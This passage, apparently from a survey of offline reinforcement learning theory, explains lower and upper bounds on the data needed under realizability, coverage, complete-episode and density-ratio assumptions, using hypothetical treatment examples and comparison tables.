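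Ni and colleagues also prove that on such lopsided datasets the Bayesian policy beats the pessimistic one by a margin that depends on two coverage ratios. The pessimistic policy's ratio can grow without limit, because one unfavourable world is enough to make it large. The Bayesian policy's ratio stays bounded because it is averaged over the posterior, the learner's probabilities for the worlds given the data. This is a weaker requirement on the data, but it relies on those probabilities being sensible. If the prior gives almost no weight to the world in which the untried action is dangerous, averaging offers little protection in that world.

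The practical algorithm, NEUBAY, approximates the posterior with a collection of learned models of the environment and trains a policy with memory inside them. Without a penalty, the main danger is that the policy exploits inflated value estimates. NEUBAY therefore simulates hundreds of steps ahead, so that the estimate at the end of a simulation has little weight. With γ = 0.99, that weight is 95% after five steps and 8% after 256. NEUBAY still uses uncertainty to cut a simulation short when the models' predictions differ too much, but not to lower the reward. Across 33 benchmark datasets, it performed about as well as the leading conservative methods and set new records on seven. It did best on data from poor policies, and on data of medium quality with moderate coverage. These tasks are all simulated, so a failed experiment at deployment only lowers the score.

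## 2021 to 2022: good coverage and a correct value function are still not enough

In late 2021, Foster, Krishnamurthy, Simchi-Levi and Xu proved that the amount of data a learner needs may grow with the number of states, even when the data cover every policy well and the candidate set contains the true value function. Chen and Jiang had conjectured this two years earlier.

Before this result, Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, had found an algorithm that needs only a realizable set, though under a stricter coverage condition. They thought this made the conjecture "much less clear". They also narrowed the search for a hard example by showing that, if any existed, one could be built with just two candidate functions or with piecewise constant ones.

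The example that Foster and colleagues found has two. For any number of states S from 9 upwards and any discount γ between ½ and 1, they construct a family of environments with at most S states and two actions, two candidate value functions, and a data distribution, with these properties:

- The value function of *every* policy is one of the two candidates.
- The concentrability coefficient is at most 16 for all policies.
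- Any algorithm with fewer than about S^(1/3) records loses a constant fraction of the largest possible return in at least one of the environments.

In this family, S can grow while every quantity in the conjecture's polynomial stays fixed, so no such polynomial can be enough.

### One choice and a hidden subset

The example has only one real decision, which can be pictured as choosing between a standard treatment and an operation for a patient. The standard treatment leads to a stable condition with a known reward. The operation leads to one of a huge number of detailed post-operative profiles, all equally likely. From there, the patient either recovers, which earns a reward of 1 at every later step, or doesn't improve, which earns nothing.

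The log also contains profiles that this operation never produces, perhaps from another hospital where patients had a different operation. Those patients either don't improve or transfer to a clinic, and the log doesn't record how they do there. A profile doesn't show which operation led to it. In the paper, the profiles are abstract states, and the ones that the second action can reach form the "planted" subset. The learner doesn't know this subset, which could be any subset of the right size.

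There are two kinds of world. The standard treatment is the better choice in world 1, and the operation is better in world 2.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of profiles that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of recovery from a planted profile | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of transfer from any other profile | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step at the clinic | 1/3 | 1 |
| **Recoveries among recorded profiles** | 1/2 × 1/4 = **1/8** | 1/4 × 1/2 = **1/8** |
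| **Transfers among recorded profiles** | 1/2 × 3/4 = **3/8** | 3/4 × 1/2 = **3/8** |
| **No improvement** | **1/2** | **1/2** |

The last three rows agree because the share of planted profiles in each world equals the chance of recovery in the other. A learner that counts outcomes therefore gets the same frequencies in both worlds.

The clinic's reward makes all profiles equally valuable within a world. In world 1, a ¾ chance of a reward of ⅓ is worth as much as a ¼ chance of a reward of 1. In world 2, both kinds of profile have a ½ chance of a reward of 1. The value function is therefore the same whichever profiles are planted, so the family has exponentially many environments but only two value functions. Because the action matters only in the first state, each environment has the same value function for all policies.

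With γ = 0.99, the standard treatment is worth 36.8 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The operation is worth 24.5 in world 1 and 49 in world 2. A learner that chooses wrongly loses a third of the achievable return in world 1 and a quarter in world 2.

### Why good coverage doesn't help

One eighth of the records start with the initial decision, half start from profiles, and the rest start from the stable condition, recovery or no improvement. Both actions are equally common in each case. A policy that always operates chooses the operation at the start with probability 1, and that choice makes up 1/16 of the log, so the ratio is 16. There are S₁ profiles, and the operation reaches each planted one with probability at most 4/S₁. Each profile-action pair makes up 1/(4S₁) of the log, so this ratio is also at most 16, as are the ratios for the final conditions. No policy can reach the clinic from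 the initial state, so the coefficient requires no records from it.

Suppose world 1 is the true world and a learner tests the value function of world 2, which is wrong. Up to a common factor, this function assigns ½ to every profile and 1 to both recovery and the clinic. Looking one step ahead with it gives ¼ for a planted profile and ¾ for any other. It therefore has a Bellman error of size ¼ at *every* profile, but the errors have opposite signs for the two kinds of profile and cancel across the log. A regression that treats all profiles alike returns exactly ½, so the wrong function appears correct.

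To detect the mistake, the learner has to examine individual profiles, and it rarely has more than one record of any of them. A single record of a new profile is uninformative because its outcome has the same probabilities in both worlds. Two records of the same profile help because their outcomes agree 62.5% of the time in world 1 and 50% in world 2. Records of the operation itself reveal a few planted profiles, but this helps only if one of those profiles occurs again elsewhere in the log. Such repeats are rare until the number of records approaches the square root of the number of profiles, as in the birthday problem.

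If a profile consists of 43 yes-or-no entries, which isn't many for a medical record, there are 8.8 trillion possible profiles. With the constants in the proof, any learner with up to about 1,000 records must choose the wrong treatment at least a quarter of the time in one of the worlds. By a rough calculation, 90 million records would contain enough repeats to tell the worlds apart with 90% reliability. Each additional yes-or-no entry doubles the number of profiles, and a continuous measurement can make it infinite.

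### How the proof works

To make the argument apply to every possible algorithm, Foster and colleagues introduce a reference world in which all profiles behave alike. Each profile leads to recovery, no improvement or transfer with probabilities 1/8, 1/2 and 3/8, and the operation can produce any profile. If logs from world 1 with a random planted subset are nearly indistinguishable from logs from the reference world, and the same is true for world 2, then logs from worlds 1 and 2 are also hard to tell apart.

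The proof measures the difference with the χ² divergence, the average squared relative difference between the probabilities that two worlds assign to a dataset. Squaring an average over subsets gives an average over pairs of random subsets I and I′. For n records the result is

$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{I,I'}\left[\left(1+\kappa\Big(\frac{|I\cap I'|}{\theta^2S_1}-1\Big)\right)^{n}\right]-1,$$

where θ is the share of planted profiles and κ is 3/8 in world 1 and 7/48 in world 2. Two random subsets have θ²S₁ profiles in common on average. For a pair with exactly this overlap, the expression in the large brackets equals 1 for any n, so the pair adds nothing to the divergence. Typical overlaps differ from the average by a fraction of order 1/√S₁, which suggests that the divergence stays small until n is of order √S₁. This matches the argument about repeats. The theorem has the smaller S^(1/3) because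 the proof uses a simple bound on unusually large overlaps, and for the conjecture any power of S is enough.

Everything in the example is small except the number of states. A version with three decisions and no discounting works equally well, and Foster and colleagues believe it is the first impossibility result for offline learning with a fixed horizon. The two candidate functions can also serve as two known features in a linear model. With d = 2 features, the 2020 lower bound of (d/2)^H records equals 1 for every H, so it doesn't rule out learning in such a model. Evaluating a given policy is as hard as choosing one, because the value of the standard treatment is known and an accurate estimate of the operation's value would show which to choose.

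### When irrelevant data do damage

Unlike the 2020 examples, where the data lacked something important, the difficulty here comes from records that shouldn't matter. If the log contained only planted profiles, a quarter of them would lead to recovery in world 1 and half in world 2, and about 30 records would identify the world with 90% reliability. Adding the other profiles hides this difference. Foster and colleagues call the problem *over-coverage*, and *strong* over-coverage when, as here, the data include states that no policy can reach. Xie and Jiang had already noticed that it could disrupt particular algorithms. The theorem shows that no algorithm can avoid it in general.

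The extra profiles create a spurious correlation because the learner observes only the overall recovery rate in the log, which is the product of how well the operation works and how many of the recorded profiles it can produce.

The concentrability coefficient barely reflects this. Replacing half of a dataset with irrelevant records at most doubles the coefficient, which accounts only for the dilution of the useful half. But in the example, the replacement turns a problem that needs 30 records into one whose difficulty has no upper limit.

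More varied data can't hurt a learner that can identify which records to ignore. If the hospital's log included the operation that preceded each profile, the learner could discard the irrelevant records and the problem would be easy again. Anyone who pools datasets therefore has a good reason to track where each record came from, even if the recorded state seems to contain everything relevant.

Pessimism doesn't solve the problem either. Both candidate functions are consistent with the log, so a pessimistic learner values the operation at 24.5 and chooses the standard treatment. In world 2, it misses a quarter of the achievable return. The previous section's guarantees of a result nearly as good as that of any policy the data cover don't apply here. These data cover the operation, but the guarantees also assume completeness or something stronger.

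### Data that real policies could have produced

No policy that starts from the initial state could have produced the log in the first example. One could hope that the difficulty disappears when all the data come from actual episodes, and a second theorem by Foster and colleagues addresses this case. Again there are two actions and two candidate functions, and the value of every policy is one of the candidates. The data now come from a policy that chooses actions at random. For any permitted coefficient C of at least 64, an algorithm can fail if it has fewer than

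$$c\cdot\min\left\{\frac{S^{1/3}}{(\log S)^2},\;2^{C/32},\;2^{1/(1-\gamma)}\right\}$$

records, where c is a fixed constant. The number of records needed is thus polynomial in the number of states or exponential in either the coefficient or the effective horizon, whichever is smallest.

If the other profiles were simply made reachable, some patients would transfer to the clinic, good coverage would require records from there, and the clinic's reward would reveal which world is real. Foster and colleagues instead add more profiles between the operation and the clinic, arranged in L layers. After the operation, half of the patients go straight to recovery or no improvement. A quarter enter layer 1, an eighth enter layer 2, and so on, and a tiny remainder go directly to the clinic. Each layer has its own planted subset, whose members lead to recovery or no improvement. The other profiles lead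 to no improvement or to *planted* profiles in the next layer, except in the last layer, where they can lead to the clinic.

Every policy now reaches the clinic with a probability of order 2^(−L), so a few records from it are enough for coverage. With 20 layers, the coefficient is at most 640, and a log of 100,000 records has only about a 1% chance of containing even one record from the clinic. Without such a record, the last layer is essentially the first example again. If its value is unknown, so is the value of the layer before it, and the uncertainty carries back to the initial decision. (For a log of this size, the proof needs about 5 × 10²⁶ states, or 89 yes-or-no entries.)

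Foster and colleagues call this *weak* over-coverage. All profiles are reachable just after the operation, but a patient who arrives from an earlier layer always has a planted profile. The recorded profiles come from patients who have just had the operation, so they include both planted and other profiles. The learner therefore can't tell what will happen to a patient who arrives later.

The second theorem guarantees only a constant loss, much smaller than the loss in the first theorem, which is a fraction of the whole return and grows with the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). With 20 layers and γ = 0.95, the two choices differ by about 0.045 points on a scale of 0 to 20, so in this instance the learner fails to distinguish between two nearly equal choices.

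The data are also somewhat artificial because all the records come from the first two steps of an episode, as Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data*. In a discounted problem this can count as full coverage, because the same states can occur at any time. But a real log would also include later steps, and those records could reveal the answer.

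Jia and colleagues therefore studied episodes with a fixed number of steps H, using data from every step under one behaviour policy. They proved that the number of records needed to evaluate a given policy can still grow exponentially in H, even with two candidate functions and a coefficient that grows only like H³. They then extended the result to logs of complete episodes, with a coefficient of order H⁵. This extension answered a question Foster and colleagues had left open.

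Unlike separate transitions, complete episodes show which states follow one another over several steps. Jia and colleagues remove this advantage by inserting many copies of each step. In a copy, one action keeps the current state and the other replaces it with a random draw from the data distribution for that step. The policy under evaluation always keeps the state, so the copies don't change its value. The behaviour policy chooses between the two actions at random, so with 11 copies of a step it fails to replace the state in only about one episode in a thousand. Complete episodes then contain hardly more information than separate transitions.

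These later results cover only the evaluation of a given policy, and they assume only that the candidate set contains that policy's value function. Foster and colleagues' examples make the stronger assumption that it contains the value function of every policy, and this difference matters here. Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024) proved in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* that complete episodes are enough to find a good policy if the values of all policies are linear in known features.

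### What the construction depends on

The environment has to be random. If each profile always led to the same outcome, a single record would show the exact look-ahead from that profile, and a learner could measure a candidate's squared Bellman error directly. An algorithm that Chen and Jiang had already analysed would then succeed with only realizability and a small concentrability coefficient. Random outcomes bias the estimate of the squared error, as an earlier section described. Examples with deterministic transitions, such as the main ones from 2020, therefore could not have proved the conjecture.

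Completeness must also fail. In world 2, looking one step ahead with world 1's value function gives ½ for planted profiles and 1/6 for the others, again leaving out a common factor. This function identifies the hidden subset, so giving it to the learner would reveal the answer. A candidate set that is complete for every environment in the family must contain a different function for each possible subset. With 8.8 trillion profiles, the logarithm of the number of functions is about 5 trillion. The sample-size formula for complete sets is proportional to this logarithm, so it gives a sample size too large to be useful.

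Chen and Jiang had identified the list of possible environments as an obstacle to any lower-bound proof. The list doesn't help the learner here either, because the logarithm of its length is proportional to the number of profiles.

As Chen and Jiang had expected, several other assumptions would work in place of completeness, including stronger forms of coverage. The next section describes them.

A learner that can interact with the environment needs no such assumption. It can perform the operation on about 30 patients and count the recoveries, and 30 is enough whether there are a thousand profiles or a trillion. Foster and colleagues conclude that the gap between offline and interactive learning can be arbitrarily large, even with two features and good coverage. But testing the operation harms patients in world 1, where the 30 do about 12 points worse on average than they would under the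 standard treatment. In world 2, if a learner that has only the log cautiously keeps to the standard treatment, every future patient does about 12 points worse on average than they would with the operation.

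## 2020 to 2025: extra assumptions that make offline learning possible again

In the operation example, a learner can't tell which of the recorded profiles the operation produces. Several additional assumptions supply this information or make it unnecessary. Some require the data to cover more states or to keep each episode in one piece. Others concern the functions available to the learner. Most of these assumptions are hard to check from a log.

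### Comparing value functions two at a time

Xie and Jiang's 2020 algorithm needs only a candidate set that contains the best policy's value function, Q\*. It relies on a property of tables that store one value for each group of state-action pairs. With such a table, least squares replaces each look-ahead with its average over the group. Averaging can't enlarge the largest error, so errors shrink by a factor of γ per round and the divergence of the 1996 example can't occur. If Q\* is also constant on each group, it is the only function that the grouped look-ahead leaves unchanged. The difference between a candidate and its grouped look-ahead therefore measures how wrong the candidate is.

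The difficulty is choosing the groups without knowing Q\*. We could group two pairs only if every candidate gives them the same value, but this produces far too many groups. With values rounded to ten levels, 50 candidates can produce 10⁵⁰ groups, while two candidates produce at most 100. Xie and Jiang therefore hold a tournament. For each candidate f and each opponent f′, the algorithm

1. groups the state-action pairs on which f is constant and f′ is constant too, after rounding;
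2. computes the grouped look-ahead of f from the log;
3. records the root-mean-square difference between f and this look-ahead.

A candidate's score is the largest difference found when comparing it with each of the other candidates, and the method selects the candidate with the lowest score. Q\* scores close to zero because it is constant on the groups in each of its comparisons. Every wrong candidate is compared with Q\*, and that comparison reveals its error. Comparisons between two wrong candidates may be meaningless, but they can only raise the scores of wrong candidates.

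In the 1996 example, suppose the candidates are the true function, which is zero in both states, and the function with values 1 and 2. The second function has a different value in each state, so each state is its own group. With γ = 0.99, its look-ahead is 1.98 in both states and its score is 0.69. The true function is selected because its score is zero.

The number of records required is of order

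$$\frac{C^2\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{\epsilon^4(1-\gamma)^8}.$$

With C = 10, γ = 0.9, 1,000 candidates and an accuracy of a tenth of the scale, this is about 10¹⁵ records, ignoring constants. The corresponding formula under completeness gives about 10⁸. The tournament also compares every pair of candidates, which is easy for a short list but impossible for all settings of a neural network. Xie and Jiang therefore suggest using it to choose among the value functions from, say, 20 training runs. Realizability then requires only that one of the 20 runs came close to Q\*, and if none did, no selection method could help much.

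### Covering every possible next state

The tournament would fail on the operation example. Each candidate function gives every profile the same value, so the algorithm puts them all in one group. In the grouped model, the operation leads to the clinic three times in eight. No real patient reaches the clinic after this operation, and the log contains no records from the clinic.

Xie and Jiang rule this out with a stronger kind of coverage. In every state, each action must have probability at least 1/C_A in the data, and for *every* state s, action a and next state s′,

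$$P(s'\mid s,a)\le C_S\,\mu(s').$$

The C in the sample size is the product C_A C_S. The second condition is essentially Munos's first coefficient, which compares single transitions with the data. It applies even to states that no policy can reach. In world 1, profiles that the operation never produces lead to the clinic with probability ¾, so the clinic must make up at least 3/(4C_S) of the log. The learner can then tell from the clinic's reward which world is real. The condition also holds under any grouping, because an average of probabilities that are each at most C_S μ(s′) is also at most C_S μ(s′).

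This is a strong assumption. If transitions are deterministic, every state that can follow another must make up at least 1/C_S of the data, so there can be at most C_S such states. A hospital that records how it randomizes treatments can check the condition on actions, but checking the condition on next states requires the transition probabilities, which are usually unknown.

### The coefficient of the grouped model

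Covering every next state is sufficient but often more than necessary. Jia and colleagues identified the quantity that determines how hard it is to evaluate a given policy when the candidate set is merely realizable. They group the states that the candidates can't distinguish and define transitions between groups by averaging over the data:

$$\bar P(\text{group}'\mid\text{group},\pi)=\frac{\sum_{s\in\text{group}}\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\mu(s,a)\,P(\text{group}'\mid s,a)}{\sum_{s\in\text{group}}\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\mu(s,a)}.$$

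The *aggregated concentrability coefficient* compares how often the policy visits groups in this model with how often the log contains them, ignoring sets of groups that the policy visits with probability below ε. In one of the paper's examples, it is exponentially larger than the original coefficient.

At every step there are three states and two actions. The first action moves the process from state 1 to state 2 and from state 2 to state 3, where it stays. The second action leaves the process in state 1 or 2 with probability ½ and otherwise moves it to state 3. Half of all episodes start in state 3 and almost all the others in state 1. The behaviour policy takes the first action with probability 1/H² and the second otherwise. The policy to evaluate always takes the first action, so it reaches state 3 by the third step.

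Now suppose the candidates can't distinguish states 1 and 2. Most records from this group come from state 1, where the first action leads to state 2, which is in the same group. The grouped model therefore predicts that the policy stays in the group for a long time. With 20 steps, the predicted probability that it is still there at the end is about 9%, although the policy actually leaves by step 3. Only about one episode in a million in the log is still in the group at the end, and the behaviour policy takes the first action in only one in 400 of those.

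| Number of steps | Original coefficient of the policy | Aggregated coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 14,000 | about 35 million |
| 40 | about 120,000 | about 130 trillion |

The original coefficient grows like H³ and the aggregated one like 2ᴴ. To turn this into a lower bound, Jia and colleagues build two worlds in which some of the grouped states have opposite rewards. They add a few states with the same rewards in both worlds, so that the worlds can't be told apart using the candidate functions or the transitions between groups. Finally, they replace each original state with a huge set of states that look different but behave alike, like the profiles in the operation example. Evaluating the policy to within ε then requires on the order of C̄/ε records, up to logarithms, where C̄ is the aggregated coefficient. A version of the tournament needs about C̄H⁶log(|ℱ|/δ)/ε⁴ records, so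 both bounds grow linearly with C̄ but depend differently on ε.

The aggregated coefficient is never larger than the next-state coefficient C_A C_S, and it can be smaller than the original one. If the candidates give all states at a step the same value, those states form a single group and the coefficient for states is 1. This depends on the candidates being right, however. Jia and colleagues also proved that without a realizable set of functions, even complete episodes with next-state coverage are not enough in the worst case.

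C̄ is easier to assess in practice than the usual coefficient, C_π. Jiang and Xie point out that C_π is generally inaccessible because it depends on where the new policy would go in the real environment. The grouped model is a small table of averages over the log, so an analyst can at least estimate it. In the operation example, the analyst would see a warning sign at once, because three eighths of the recorded profiles lead to the clinic and no record starts there.

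### What complete episodes add

With complete episodes, a learner in the operation example could skip the profiles and count recoveries after the operation. Tkachuk and colleagues turned this kind of skipping into a general method. They assume that the data cover all policies, that one behaviour policy produced complete episodes, and that the value of *every* memoryless policy (one whose choices depend only on the current state) is linear in d known features.

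Linearity for every policy says a lot about the environment. Take two policies, π and π′, that differ only in one state s′ of the next level. Their values at an earlier pair (s,a) differ by

$$P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[V^{\pi}(s')-V^{\pi'}(s')\big],$$

where V is the value of a state under the policy. Both values are linear in φ(s,a), so their difference is too. The bracket doesn't depend on s or a, and dividing by it shows that the transition probability itself is linear in the features. If this holds for all states, the environment is low-rank with known features, and completeness follows.

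The division fails if the choice of action in s′ makes no difference, and it is unreliable if the difference is tiny. In the operation example, the action matters only in the first state, so we can't use linearity to infer how the profiles arise. Weisz and colleagues had shown in 2023 that skipping such low-stakes states leaves an approximately low-rank environment. Tkachuk and colleagues skip them in the log by keeping whatever action the behaviour policy took, adding up the rewards along the way, and resuming at the next state where the choice matters. This loses little because the choices in the skipped states hardly affect the outcome. It requires complete episodes, since we can't tell from separate transitions where a skipped stretch ends.

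The learner doesn't know which states are low-stakes, so it considers every possible skipping rule. It discards those that leave the value estimates too uncertain on the logged data, then picks the remaining rule with the highest predicted value at the start. This is optimistic, the opposite of the approach in the section on pessimism. Optimism is safe here because the data cover all policies, so an estimate that is precise on the logged data is also precise in the states the chosen policy visits.

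The number of episodes required is of order C⁴H⁷d⁴/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. With C = 4, ten steps (H = 10), two features (d = 2) and an allowed error of 1 on a scale of 0 to 10 (ε = 1), that is about 41 billion. Nobody has found an efficient way to search over skipping rules, so for now the result shows how much data is enough but doesn't provide a usable algorithm.

This result is compatible with that of Jia and colleagues, who proved that evaluating a policy can take exponentially many complete episodes even when the data cover all policies. Jia and colleagues assume a linear value function only for the policy being evaluated, while Tkachuk and colleagues assume one for every policy. The subtraction above needs two policies with linear values, so under the weaker assumption a learner can't use it to deduce that the transitions have a simple form. The papers also study different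 tasks, since Jia and colleagues evaluate a given policy and Tkachuk and colleagues look for a good one, but that doesn't explain the different results. In 2025, Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan proved that complete episodes are enough for evaluation too if every policy's value is linear.

Keeping episodes intact is one of the few precautions here that a data collector can choose to take. It may require only a patient identifier and a time stamp on each record, and it never removes information. Nobody can check the assumption that every policy's value is linear, because it covers policies nobody has tried. The theorem also assumes a single behaviour policy. If several doctors with different habits each treated their own patients, the log mixes several policies, and the current proof doesn't immediately apply.

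### Adding density ratios

All the methods so far in this section need data on many policies, including bad ones. Methods that model *density ratios* can avoid this. The density ratio of a policy is the function w = d^π/μ, whose largest value is the concentrability coefficient. With it, the identity for the error in a predicted value becomes an average over the log:

$$J_f(\pi)-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_\mu\big[w(s,a)\,(f-\mathcal T^\pi f)(s,a)\big].$$

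The right-hand side has no squared terms, so one recorded next state per record is enough. In the earlier example of an action that leads to a state worth 0 or 100, a prediction of 50 is 50 too high half the time and 50 too low the other half, so the errors cancel, as they should. If the learner has a second set of functions, 𝒲, that contains the right ratio, it does not need completeness, because it can reject any candidate f whose weighted average error is far from zero for some w in 𝒲.

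This gives the learner substantial information. In the operation example, the ratio for "always operate" is positive on the profiles that the operation produces and zero on the others, so it identifies the hidden subset. These methods don't contradict the lower bound because a set 𝒲 that works for the whole family of environments would have to be enormous.

Earlier methods of this type needed either the ratios or the value functions of all candidate policies. Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, reduced the requirement to one function in each set. They treat learning as a linear program, which searches directly for the occupancy with the highest average reward. The constraint is that visits to each state must equal starts there plus arrivals from other states. Writing the occupancy as w times the data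 distribution, and using a function v to enforce the constraint, gives the problem

$$\max_{w\in\mathcal W}\min_{v\in\mathcal V}\;(1-\gamma)\mathbb E[v(s_0)]+\mathbb E_\mu\big[w(s,a)\,(r+\gamma v(s')-v(s))\big]-\alpha\,\mathbb E_\mu\big[w(s,a)^2\big].$$

The learned policy multiplies the behaviour policy's probability of each action by w(s,a), then rescales the results to sum to 1. If nobody recorded the behaviour policy, the method first estimates it by imitation.

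The last term, a penalty for straying from the data, is essential. Suppose a patient can have treatment L or treatment R. L always works, while R works only if the doctor then picks the right one of two follow-up drugs, and the log contains no follow-up decisions. If the doctor makes the best decisions, both treatments are worth 1. Without the penalty, the objective can be equally high for a w that chooses L and a w that chooses R, even with infinite data. A learner that chooses R then has to guess the drug. With the penalty, only one w maximizes the objective once v is correct.

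The penalty also explains the large sample size. With n records, the estimate of the objective is off by at most about 1/√n. The penalty's curvature is proportional to α, so the squared error in w is at most about 1/(α√n), and the loss is roughly the square root of that. For a fixed α, reaching an accuracy of ε takes about 1/ε⁴ records, but the result is only close to the best *penalized* policy. To come within ε of the truly best policy, α has to shrink in proportion to ε, which raises the number of records to about 1/ε⁶. Halving the error then takes 64 times as much data. With a coefficient of 2 and γ = 0.9, reaching a tenth of the scale takes about 64 trillion records, before constants and logarithms.

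The two realizability assumptions concern the *penalized* solutions, which depend on α. Zhan and colleagues show that once α is small enough, the ratio is exactly that of an optimal policy and the value function is close to the usual one. The threshold for α depends on the environment, so a practitioner doesn't know it. Their simplest theorem for competing with the best policy also requires data that cover both that policy and the best penalized policy. A variant removes this requirement by capping the ratio w at a number the user chooses and competing with the best policy within the cap. The user then sets the coverage level instead of assuming it, but the candidate sets must contain the solutions of the capped problem.

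### A clear best action

Chen and Jiang (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability*, assume a *value gap* instead of using a penalty, meaning that in every state the best action is better than any other by at least a fixed amount. The learner again needs data on only the best policy, along with sets that contain that policy's value function and density ratio.

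A gap limits how often the learned policy can differ from the best one. Among the candidates that pass the weighted test and have a sufficient gap themselves, the learner chooses the one with the lowest predicted value at the start. Q\* is among them, so this prediction is no higher than the best policy's true value. Along the best policy's path, the weighted errors telescope. Apart from sampling error, the prediction therefore equals the best policy's true value plus the total difference between the values the chosen function assigns to its own top actions and to the best policy's actions. That total must then be close to zero. If it is at most 0.5 points per episode and the gap is 5 points, each disagreement adds at least 5 points to the total, so the learned policy disagrees with the best one on at most 0.1 decisions per episode on average. At least 90% of episodes would then go exactly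 as under the best policy.

Without a gap, a function could prefer the wrong action everywhere by a negligible amount and still pass. The example with treatments L and R starts with a tie, so the gap assumption excludes it. Real decisions often have near-ties, and a continuous range of doses usually has no gap at all, because a dose slightly off the best one is almost as good. The size of the gap in Q\* is also unknown before learning. Realizability can't be verified either, but adding functions to the set can't break it, whereas doing so can break completeness.

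### Which combinations work

The table lists the main combinations for large state spaces. "Possible" means that a polynomial number of records is enough, whether or not an efficient algorithm is known. "All policies" and "one policy" refer to bounded concentrability coefficients. Che has a similar table that lists the result of Jia and colleagues under single-policy coverage, but the theorem of Jia and colleagues is stronger because it holds even when the data cover all policies. The table omits one important case, completeness for the best next action with data on only one policy, because a later section covers it.

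| Coverage | What the candidate set contains | Data | Task | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All policies | Every look-ahead (completeness) | Transitions | Find a policy | Possible | Chen and Jiang (2019) |
| One policy | Every look-ahead, for every policy | Transitions | Find a policy | Possible | Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) |
| Features only | Every policy's value, linear | Transitions | Either | Impossible | Wang and colleagues (2020) |
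| All policies | Every policy's value | Transitions | Either | Impossible | Foster and colleagues (2022) |
| Every next state | The best policy's value | Transitions | Find a policy | Possible | Xie and Jiang |
| One policy, or a chosen cap | Penalized value and density ratio | Transitions | Find a policy | Possible | Zhan and colleagues |
| One policy | The best policy's value, with a gap, and its density ratio | Transitions | Find a policy | Possible | Chen and Jiang (2022) |
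| All policies | The evaluated policy's value | Complete episodes | Evaluate | Impossible | Jia and colleagues |
| All policies | Every policy's value, linear | Complete episodes | Find a policy | Possible | Tkachuk and colleagues |
| All policies | Every policy's value, linear | Complete episodes | Evaluate | Possible | Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025) |
| All policies | Every policy's value, linear | Complete episodes from a mixture of policies | Find a policy | Unresolved | Limitation noted by Tkachuk and colleagues |
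| All policies | Only the best policy's value | Complete episodes | Find a policy | Unresolved | Outside the theorem of Jia and colleagues, which covers evaluation |

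## 2021 to 2026: data fixed in advance compared with interaction

Most of the lower bounds so far use a dataset chosen as part of the proof, along with the environment, so they don't rule out that better data would help. Two papers from 2020 and 2021 prove exponential lower bounds that hold even when the learner chooses how to collect the data, as long as it chooses before seeing any results.

### A ten-stage treatment

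A hypothetical treatment has ten stages, with four options at each. One option lets the treatment continue, and the other three end it in a visible failure. The right options are the same for every patient, but nobody knows them yet.

If doctors choose at random, a patient completes all ten stages with probability 1/4¹⁰, about one in a million. An offline learner can identify the correct option at stage 10 either from a completed treatment or by seeing the other three options fail. Both require patients who reach stage 10, and only one in 262,144 does. The learner needs three such patients on average, so the log must contain about 790,000 patients, nearly all of whose treatments fail.

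An interactive learner tries options at stage 1 until one works, uses that option for every later patient, and moves on to stage 2. It fails at most three times per stage, because after three failures the fourth option must be right. The learner therefore needs at most 31 patients, with at most 30 failures and an average of 15.

A recording of one competent doctor is better still, because it contains the right option at every stage, so a learner that copies it causes no failures.

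| Source of the data | Patients needed | Failures | Who bears them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random log | about 790,000 on average | nearly all | Patients in the log |
| Interaction | at most 31 | at most 30 | The learner's first patients |
| One competent demonstration | 1 | 0 | Nobody new |

The first and third rows look equally safe if we consider only what the algorithm does, since neither learner experiments on anyone. The demonstration takes little effort because the doctor already knew the treatment, and whatever it took to discover that treatment happened earlier. The recording also contains nothing about the other 30 options, so the learner can't use it to find a gentler treatment if one exists.

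Shortening the random log shifts harm to deployment. With a log of 1,000 patients, the learner can usually identify the first five options and has to guess most of the rest. It has roughly a one in a thousand chance of guessing right, and if it guesses wrong, its treatment fails for every patient.

The number 30 depends on failures being visible immediately. If a wrong option showed its effect only after stage 10, the interactive learner would have to try whole sequences, and in the worst case more than a million patients would fail before it found the right sequence. This is the same problem as the tree in the section on concentrability, where exploration doesn't help either.

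### Why no logging policy is good enough

Theorists call the ten-stage chain a combination lock. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, used it to prove a lower bound for finite environments. They had in mind applications such as healthcare, where the people responsible want to approve a fixed logging policy before anyone collects data. With S states, A actions and H steps, any such policy needs at least on the order of

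$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}\,\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes before any algorithm can find a policy within ε of the best one with probability 1 − δ. The factor 1/ε² appears because the reward at the end of their lock is noisy. For ten steps, four actions, at least 11 states and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 100 million episodes, leaving out constants and the logarithm.

The exponent contains the smaller of the horizon and S − 1, where S is the number of states, because both limit how many correct choices in a row a combination lock can require. The horizon limits the number of steps, and the shortest route to a state never visits any state twice, so it takes at most S − 1 steps. If either the horizon or the number of states is fixed, the bound is polynomial in the other parameters.

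Choosing uniformly at random is the best logging policy in the worst case. Suppose the doctors take a favourite option 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If the lock requires an unpopular option at every stage, a patient completes it once in ten billion attempts, compared with once in a million under uniform choice.

Starting from a good policy doesn't help in the worst case either, because a policy can be good without trying to open the lock. If the prize inside is worth only 2ε, a policy that ignores it is already within 2ε of the best, and improving on it to within ε still means opening the lock. By contrast, a log from a slightly careless expert would make the lock quick to open, since a doctor who picks the right option 90% of the time completes all ten stages with 35% of patients. Xiao and colleagues criticise the standard benchmarks for almost always using data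 from a noisy version of a near-optimal policy, which favours pessimistic algorithms and which they consider unrealistic.

They also proved a nearly matching upper bound. With uniformly random data, it is enough to count the recorded transitions, build a model from the counts and plan in it. This takes about S³A^{min(H,S)+2}/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) episodes in the discounted setting. For long-run average reward, the sample complexity is infinite because states that are arbitrarily hard to reach can still affect the average.

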